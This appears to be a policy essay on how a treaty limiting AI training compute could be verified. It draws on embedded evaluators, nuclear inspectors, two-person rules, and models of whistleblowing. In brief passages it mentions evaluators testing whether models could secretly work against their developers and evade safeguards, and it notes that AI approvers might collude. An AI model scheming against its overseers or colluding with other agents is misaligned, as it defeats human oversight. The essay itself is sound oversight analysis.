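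OpenAI relies on a committee of directors. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices based on internal* reports that the company's Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee would keep this power and that Kolter would stay off the for-profit company's board.

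A power over releases comes too late to enforce a training limit, which a company breaks during the run.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI spread the responsibility more widely. The table uses the safety frameworks that these three companies published in 2025:

| Company | Who checks | Who appoints and can dismiss them | Can they stop a training run? | Do they owe a government a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
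| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | He can withhold approval where the policy requires it | No |
| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee | The board | It has a stated power over releases, not training | No |
| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | Management | No individual has a stated power to do so | No, but the company aims to tell the authorities about a serious risk to the public that it has not reduced |
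| Meta | Senior executives who review risk assessments | Management | Yes, the company says it will stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | No |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Management | They have no stated power to do so | No, but the company says it would notify law enforcement of an imminent threat |

SB 53 requires the companies to report serious incidents to California, but it does not place that duty on any of these people personally. They may also go to the authorities themselves, and SB 53 protects employees who manage catastrophic risk if they do, but it does not require them to. None of them has a right of refusal like the one that export rules give an empowered official. At Meta, the people entitled to stop a dangerous run are the same executives who would decide to continue it.

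### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of checks, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out nearly word for word:

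1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that somebody fixes the problems they find.

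If the companies did all this, the board could learn about missing logs from the engineer's team, the internal checkers or the auditor. That would be better than relying on a single chain of sub-certifications.

The accord leaves out most of what would make these checks dependable. National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and sets no qualifications for auditors. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, keep the report secret and tell the public that it passed. The board committee must ensure that somebody fixes the problems, but the accord does not require it to suspend a model or tell the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text suggests it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

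The accord's text gives little support for the idea that directors would be personally liable for ignoring a warning, even though the fourth layer ends with named directors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise as "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which commits the companies and includes no promise by the directors themselves.

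A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC could act against a company that breaks one. It also suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, in which case a company would look negligent if it skipped its audits and then had an accident. Both risks would fall mainly on the company. The FTC can pursue individuals who took part in a deception or controlled it, but it would be unlikely to pursue a director who only sat on the committee.

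The most plausible personal claim comes from corporate law that long predates the accord. In Delaware, where several of these companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up any oversight system, or who set one up but knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety.

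An AI company that follows the accord will have a committee, so its directors will be harder to accuse than Blue Bell's of failing to set up any oversight system. It will be easier to prove that they ignored a warning, because the committee will have received the auditor's report. Even then, shareholders must prove bad faith, and the directors would normally pay damages to the company rather than to anyone its models had harmed. Courts have also been much more willing to apply the duty of oversight to lawbreaking than to business risk, and violating a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal.

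The accord probably adds a little to directors' exposure, mostly by creating evidence of what they knew. A cautious director might therefore ask for vaguer reports. A law could prevent this by requiring auditors to send the committee their full findings, with a copy to the government.

### Outsiders with a desk

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive had called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access", a more intrusive check than an annual audit (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,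 he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent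 chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. That worry is reasonable, but the restriction could make a compute limit harder to check. A common way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the model's parameter count by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. If the parameter count is off limits as part of the architecture, an evaluator would have to estimate compute from how many chips ran, for how long and how close to full capacity.

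Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details of its computing power as a trade secret. A treaty verifier would need those details but would not need to publish them.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to one person familiar with them.

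OpenAI's version, which it announced on November 16, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organizations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
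- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

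None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators also have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

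Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable.

Apollo's terms include an early form of attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in March. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can look for independent proof or ask OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

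This gives outsiders something like the missing signature that would alert a treaty verifier. However, the published terms describe an attestation by OpenAI and do not name anyone who would be held responsible for a lie. The engineer may also decide not to mention the monitoring system, since her employer will probably learn that someone has mentioned it.

She might have a reason to be careful. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, according to thezvi. All three criticized the new terms and argued that OpenAI could easily hide what it wanted to. They may resent the company, but they know better than most people what an outsider would miss there.

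OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its concern about security is fair, because every outside group with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public AI models, although METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

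The pilots do not fulfill Altman's pledge, because someone who can speak only to approved colleagues and is due to leave in four months does not have ordinary employee access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, but it also rests on a voluntary promise. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. A law would be most useful for companies that have made no such pledge, and it would stop the others from withdrawing access after a bad report. It could also set a reporting deadline, such as the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act would give its verification organizations.

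### Inspectors who work for a government

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, as Scher and colleagues note when they look for precedents for monitoring data centers. NRC rules require the plant to give the inspectors office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The plant's owner pays for the inspectors' time through fees to the NRC, but does not choose or promote them.

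Meat inspectors have more direct power over production. American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are on site. An AI agreement could similarly bar a developer from running a large cluster on any day it kept the inspector out.

Even inspectors with permanent access can miss a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal liner to hold back the cooling water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the steel corroded.

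The company had misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had examined the lid. Juries later convicted an engineer and a former manager of concealing information from the NRC, though neither went to prison. The case is a good argument for having attestations as well as inspectors, because the inspectors relied partly on statements by plant staff and the law made individuals answerable for those statements.

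Unlike the NRC's inspectors, the American and Chinese auditors in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could work for a rival government. Article IX would place them in, for example, former AI research companies and projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. A Chinese auditor might work at a former American AI lab, and an American auditor in Hangzhou. They would report to an Executive Council led by the two countries, keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

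| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors | Article IX auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | Anthropic, if METR agrees | OpenAI, if Apollo agrees | The NRC | The United States and China |
| What they can see | Roughly what the company's risk staff see, with exclusions | Agreed models, periods and questions | What a regular plant employee can | The draft does not specify |
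| Who gets their findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | The NRC | The Executive Council |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | Yes, because it is voluntary | It ends after four months | No | No |

The obvious objection to Article IX is espionage. Anthropic will not routinely show its models' architecture to a friendly American nonprofit, so it would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese official. The treaty would weaken this objection somewhat, because these organizations would have stopped frontier research and would have fewer new secrets to protect, though their old secrets would still be valuable.

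Rival governments have accepted each other's inspectors before, but at a greater distance. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the plants. Inspectors outside a data center could similarly measure its power use and network traffic, but they would learn very little about a few researchers using eight chips, which is why the draft calls for auditors inside.

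The number of people to watch might be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. A few dozen auditors could get to know most of these critical staff by name, and would notice if ten of them stopped coming to work.

### Who should pay the auditor?

The best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Normally each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, as AI companies may under the White House accord. An auditor who reports too many violations can expect to lose customers.

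Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years, leaving the rest under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
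- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams measured a random sample of the same smokestacks and pipes again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for one kind of particulate pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Overall, about 29 percent of the old audits falsely reported that a factory complied. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. The factories under it also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

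The auditors in both groups came from the same pool of firms, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. But the random assignment and the repeat measurements began at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who pays. Auditors who know that somebody may repeat their measurements have a good reason to be honest, regardless of who pays them.

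Embedded evaluators at AI companies already meet part of this standard. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably withstand losing access to any one developer. But the companies still choose their evaluators, so even an evaluator that takes no money from them has a reason to avoid offending them if it wants to be invited back.

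A government could copy the Gujarat design by charging each developer a fee, choosing its evaluator at random from an approved list, and sending a different team to repeat some of the checks. The list would be short at first. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a random choice among three or four qualified groups would often give a company the same evaluator as the year before. A factory's emissions can usually be measured again a week later, but a training run may be over by then, so the developer would have to keep logs that it could not edit to let the second team examine the same run as the first.

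## What do nuclear two-person rules show about guarding against insiders?

Under the two-person rule, no one may act on a nuclear weapon unless two authorized people are present or consent. People who handle the weapons have to check one another during the work, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake or an act of sabotage later. In Gujarat, by contrast, the second teams repeated the auditors' measurements after the auditors had left.

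### How the rule works

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) calls the rule the "two-person concept". Each member of a team must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. She must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to recognize a wrong act promptly. A guard who can't tell a routine test from an arming step therefore doesn't count as the second person, even if she watches the whole time.

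The area around a weapon is a "no-lone zone", where nobody may be alone. If a technician's partner leaves her alone with an open missile for two minutes while he fetches a tool, anyone who notices must report a violation. This applies even if she touched nothing, because the opportunity to tamper is itself the violation. If she starts a wrong procedure while he is there, he must stop her and report it immediately.

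The military uses the rule in three ways:

- **Access to weapons.** Two people stay with the weapon and watch each other.
- **Launch.** In a missile silo's control center, two people have to turn two keys within a short time. The keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.
- **Codes.** Two people watch over devices that hold launch codes. Otherwise the devices go under tamper seals or into a vault that no one can open alone.

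The keys and the vault work even if the second person isn't paying attention, but watching a colleague depends on attention, which tends to fade when nothing ever goes wrong.

| Threat | Does the rule stop it? |
| --- | --- |
| One person makes a mistake | Usually, if the other is competent and paying attention |
| One person attempts sabotage | Usually, for the same reason |
| Two people agree to break the rules | No |
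| A superior orders both of them to act | No |

The U.S. Air Force tries to make collusion harder by restricting who can work together. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the person who controls entry to a zone can't pair with someone inside it. The Air Force also keeps teams that could reach a weapon free of people with Sigma 14 access, which covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards.

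None of this protects against an order from above, and the military didn't intend it to. The safety standards require measures against deliberate arming or launch, "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

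Launch officers check that an order is authentic, and a two-person rule at an AI company could easily work the same way. Two engineers might confirm that the chief executive had approved a training run without asking whether the agreement allowed it. The law would have to require them to check that as well.

### Screening the two people

The two-person rule assumes that at least one of the two is reliable. The US military therefore has a personnel reliability program, which continually screens people trusted with nuclear weapons or materials. It also covers people who work with command systems, according to ClearanceJobs (2025). Candidates go through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their records and an interview. Commanders can later suspend or remove ("decertify") them over illness, crime, drugs, security violations, unpaid debts or unexplained wealth.

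The Energy Department, whose laboratories and plants design and build the warheads, has a similar program. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), in part 712 of title 10 of the federal regulations, requires these checks:

| Check | When |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisor's review, medical assessment, management evaluation and security review | Every year |
| Interview with a psychologist | Every year |
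| Psychological test | On entry and every third year |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | At least once a year, with two hours' notice at most |
| Visit to a program doctor or psychologist | After five or more consecutive days of sick leave |

Supervisors also look for "recurring financial irresponsibility", presumably because a person in debt is easier to bribe. Any doubt about an employee counts against her. A supervisor who reasonably believes she is unreliable must take her off these duties at once and tell the program's managers within 24 hours.

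Employees must report any behavior by a certified colleague that could make him unreliable. Reporting a friend is easier if it does him less harm, and the Department of Energy specifies that temporary removal is a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut his pay.

A rule that the Department of Energy (2026) published in May would make these regulations expire five years after July 13, 2026, unless the department extends them.

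The most detailed public figures on removals come from Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, who used the Pentagon's annual reports:

| Year | People in the military program | People removed | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

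Over the 16 years, commanders removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals, mental or character traits for 20 percent, court-martial or other serious lawbreaking for 16 percent, and poor attitude for 15 percent. Abrams thinks the rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981.

He also infers that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. This doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number of people commanders removed in 1990. Some of them had only a bad attitude, and the figure excludes any unstable people the commanders missed.

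Newer removal figures are hard to find. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by the US Congress's auditing office (GAO), counted 10,603 people in the program at the end of 2016. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff were in a separate program.

Several cases at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State suggest that the duty to report colleagues is the weakest part of the system. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine guard, killed himself on duty. For weeks he had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Abrams writes that a report of this behavior would have led to Jelly's removal.

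A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who worked on a submarine's missile fire control, murdered two fellow crew members and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. The Navy found that people had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Both men had valid certifications.

An AI agreement could reasonably require financial checks on the people who approve large training runs. Medical and psychological screening would be harder to justify, and it could be used against the wrong people. The Energy Department's list of warning signs includes "failure to comply with work directives" and hostility toward authority. A manager might use those words to describe an officer who refused to sign an attestation. The verifier should therefore review any removal of an approver or embedded officer on such grounds.

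### The Minot flight

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. The crew didn't know the warheads were there. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened.

The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The missiles hung in groups of six from frames called pylons, and the plan for that day listed two pylons. Staff at Minot then replaced one of them in the plan with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They didn't update the internal documents that the crews used each day, so the crews went to fetch the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

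Four groups should have noticed:

1. The crew that opened the storage building had to check every missile in it before anyone did anything else. This should have taken about 45 minutes. They did not check properly.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them to the aircraft. At Minot, convoy crews had got into the habit of hooking up the trailer while the first check was still going on.
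3. The aircraft's crew chief had to check them before accepting the load.
4. The aircrew had to check each missile before accepting it.

The last three groups also skipped their checks. Nobody noticed the mistake until a convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

The four groups' checks were not independent. If they had been, and each group missed a warhead one time in ten, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times. When everybody assumes that an earlier crew has looked, four checks may be little better than one. Two people who trust the same paperwork can miss the same error, even if neither is ever alone.

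Visible warnings had also become weaker. Crews had once put placards and orange cones around pylons without warheads, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Defense Science Board found that some crews did not think "verify" meant they had to look at the missile.

The Air Force had also stopped requiring signatures for bomber weapons. Previously, each crew had checked the serial numbers and signed a form when it handed the weapons to the next crew. The old procedure would probably have exposed the mistake, unless the crews had copied the numbers from old paperwork. The board recommended bringing back the signatures.

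The Air Force relieved four senior officers of command and decertified a bomb wing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also issued a 153-page instruction that put a single munitions officer in charge of custody, the Associated Press reported. More written procedures were not an obvious remedy, since crews had ignored the existing ones. Inspectors had also missed the shortcuts, partly because their exercises sometimes involved preparing only one aircraft. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*.

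### The Malmstrom exam scandal

The officers who would launch America's land-based missiles work in pairs underground. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, they took monthly exams on subjects such as launch procedures and code handling. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that officers there had been sharing the answers, sometimes by text message. It eventually suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known and kept quiet.

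These people had all passed the reliability screening, and the Air Force expected them to report one another. It discovered the cheating only because investigators were looking into a separate drug case.

Most of the officers could probably have passed without cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. An officer who reported the cheating would have damaged her friends' careers, and perhaps her own if she had ever accepted an answer. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the exams pass-or-fail, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

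The officers who kept quiet about cheating might still have reported sabotage. They may have thought the cheating was harmless because they believed they knew the material. But engineers could persuade themselves that a training run slightly over a legal limit is harmless too, especially if they considered the limit arbitrary and their bonuses depended on the model.

The scandal led to two Pentagon reviews of the nuclear forces. One recommended that inspectors spend less time auditing the reliability program's records and more time examining how commanders learn about problems, according to GAO. Inspectors began asking staff what they would do in particular situations. A verifier could ask an AI company's approvers similar questions, because a complete set of signatures doesn't show that anybody would object to a bad request.

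### Two-party authorization for model weights

AI developers already use a version of the two-person rule to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, recommended that developers tighten access to the weights, including by requiring more than one person to authorize it. Anthropic adopted two-party authorization for access to weights as part of the ASL-3 security standard, which it activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

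In a typical system of this kind, an engineer asks for access for a limited time and explains why she needs it. A colleague approves the request, and the software records both names. Unlike the second person under the nuclear rule, the colleague may then go back to his own work. If the engineer does something else with her access, he won't see it unless someone monitors the session.

Anthropic amended its policy that month so that its standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, or insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic did not promise that two-party authorization would stop these insiders, though it still makes theft harder for them and for an outsider who has stolen one employee's password.

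Two-party authorization is still voluntary for companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have safety frameworks that cover the protection of unreleased weights, but it doesn't require two-party authorization. The practice becomes binding on a large developer only if the developer includes it in its framework.

### A two-person rule for training runs

A rule about access to finished weights guards against theft, but it does little to enforce a limit on training, because the company already owns the weights it trains. To enforce that limit, an AI agreement would need to require two people to approve a training run before it starts.

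The agreement could set the threshold for approval in chip time. Figures from Scher and colleagues imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. A hundred chips running for a day, or 100 "chip-days", could therefore perform about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the level at which their draft treaty requires approval. (Chips run faster with less precise numbers, so the agreement would have to define the rate.)

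Suppose a team wants 1,000 chips for ten days:

1. An engineer submits a request that states the number of chips, the time, the purpose and any saved model from which the run will start.
2. A senior researcher from another team checks that the code matches the request.
3. The embedded officer's technical deputy calculates the compute. Ten days on 1,000 chips is at most 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the 10^24 limit. But if the saved model already took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the total could reach 1.16 × 10^24, and she should refuse.
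4. If both approve, they sign digitally. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, won't start the run without both signatures, and it stops the run after ten days.
5. Either approver can look at the run while it is going on and stop it.

The people who administer the scheduler should not be approvers, for the same reason that the Air Force keeps people with Sigma 14 access off its teams. Both approvers should also be human, because two AI agents based on the same model might make the same mistake or cooperate in ways their developers did not expect.

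Approvers who see hundreds of harmless requests may start approving them without reading them, as the crews at Minot stopped looking at missiles. The verifier could test them by occasionally submitting a request that breaks the limit in a way a careful reader would notice. The company should also keep approvers' pay and promotion independent of how quickly runs start.

A chief executive could still choose two loyal approvers, so a stronger version would require one of the signatures to come from an employee of the verifier. The U.S. Air Force offers a partial precedent. At allied bases that store American nuclear weapons, it lets foreign nationals join two-person teams if their own country screens them in an equivalent way. AI companies would object much more strongly, because an outsider who approves runs would see their research plans and could delay their work.

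Even the weaker version would give an executive something solid to rely on when she signs an attestation:

| What she attests | Records that support it |
| --- | --- |
| No run exceeded 10^24 FLOP | Chip time used by each run, plus the compute behind any saved model it started from |
| Two authorized people approved every run above 100 chip-days | Both digital signatures, with dates and times |
| Nobody bypassed the scheduler, except in the cases listed | A log of overrides and changes by administrators |
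| She has disclosed every refusal | Rejected requests, with the approvers' reasons |

The company should send copies of these records to an outside party as it creates them, so that nobody can rewrite them before the signing date. Similarly, during some missile maintenance, Air Force crews confirm the serial number of a door seal with people at another site.

The records cover only jobs that went through the scheduler. To look for others, the verifier could compare the chip time in the logs with the total available. A company with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 11,600 of them at full speed. A forbidden run could therefore use only 0.13 percent of the available chip time, so the company would have to account for nearly all of it, including time when chips were idle or under repair.

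## When does personal liability make shared silence too costly?

Complete chip records make it riskier to sign a false attestation, but an executive who knows about a forbidden training run also takes a risk if she refuses to sign. She may lose her job, her unvested shares and most of her friends at the company, all of which she would keep by lying unless a court convicted her.

### One signer

Suppose the executive cares only about her own interests. She should refuse when p × S > R, where:

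- p is the chance that a court convicts her if she lies
- S is what a conviction would cost her
- R is what refusing would cost her

S and R are in dollars, so she has to put a dollar value on years in prison. If p is 5 percent, S is $50 million and R is $10 million, lying costs her $2.5 million on average. That is less than R, so she lies.

A government can change her decision by raising p above 20 percent, since 20 percent of $50 million is $10 million. Or it can cut R below $2.5 million, for example by requiring the company to let a signer who refuses keep her shares and two years' pay. Longer sentences are a poor substitute. With p at 5 percent, S would have to exceed $200 million, and if ten years in prison would ruin an executive, she probably doesn't fear twenty years twice as much.

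Raising p that far is difficult because somebody has to discover the lie and a court then has to convict her. Suppose the verifier discovers a third of false attestations, about the share of corporate frauds that come to light, and courts convict 15 percent of the signers it catches. Multiplying these rates gives the 5 percent. Even if the verifier caught every liar, p would only rise to 15 percent, and she would still lie. Prosecutors would also have to win more cases, but they struggle to prove what an executive knew. A law can reduce R more directly, though it can't stop her colleagues from resenting her.

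### More signers

Now suppose the company needs several signatures, and each signer independently refuses or reports the violation with probability q. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one speaks up is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n. The second column of this table uses a q of 10 percent:

| Signers | Chance that at least one speaks up | The same, if there is a 50% chance that all were chosen for loyalty |
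| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The third column shows what happens if the signers are not independent. A chief executive who plans a violation would like to pick signers who will never refuse. If he has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, no number of signers can raise the chance of a refusal above 50 percent. If the verifier had a say in choosing the signers and cut the executive's chance of success to 10 percent, the chance of a refusal with twenty signers would be 79 percent.

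Loyalty is only one reason people stay silent together. They may also share a bonus or a lawyer, or all think the rule is silly. If each of the 92 missile officers suspended at Malmstrom had independently had a 10 percent chance of reporting the exam cheating, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would have been about one in 16,000.

### Waiting for a colleague to speak

People may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person acts, but anyone who acts bears a personal loss. For example, several engineers might know about a forbidden run and all want it to stop, but any engineer who reported it would lose half as much as she gained from stopping it.

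Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the standard solution. An engineer who is sure that a colleague will report the run should keep quiet, and one who is sure that nobody else will should report it. In equilibrium, each engineer reports with a probability v that leaves the others indifferent between the two. If stopping the run is worth b to each of them and reporting costs c, this happens when

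(1 − v)^(n − 1) = c/b

The left side is the chance that all of an engineer's colleagues keep quiet, so in this example it is always one half, however many colleagues she has. With two engineers, each keeps quiet half the time, and both do so 25 percent of the time. With ten, the other nine still have a 50 percent chance of all keeping quiet, but the tenth now keeps quiet 93 percent of the time. The chance that nobody speaks rises to 46 percent:

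| Engineers who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% |

People volunteer more often than the model predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, with a benefit of €10 and a volunteering cost of €5 or €8. In a group of 103 with the lower cost, the prediction was under 1 percent, but 21 percent volunteered. All 16 groups of 15 or more people had at least one volunteer. Among groups of three, 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher cost.

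Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. Their model can explain this because it includes some randomness in people's choices. In a large group, somebody is likely to act even if, in theory, they shouldn't.

These results are encouraging for an agreement that relies on many witnesses, but they don't transfer easily to an AI company. Speaking up cost the participants a few euros, while an engineer could lose her career. Everyone in the experiment also gained when somebody volunteered, but many of the engineer's colleagues may want the run to continue.

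Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, tested a situation closer to reporting. One player divided a pot of money among several others, only some of whom (the insiders) knew how big it was. When the pot was large, an insider gained nothing by revealing its size. Close to 60 percent revealed it anyway if nobody else could, but only 20 percent did if another insider could too. When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. Having another insider present then made no difference.

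A duty to sign gives each person a selfish reason of this kind. In the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, an engineer who keeps quiet does best when a colleague speaks, because the run stops at no cost to her. If she has signed a false attestation, a colleague who speaks may send her to prison. Suppose that a colleague's evidence raises her chance of conviction from 5 to 50 percent. With the same S and R as before, her expected costs are:

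| What she does | Nobody else speaks | Somebody else speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She signs falsely | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| She refuses | $10 million | $10 million |

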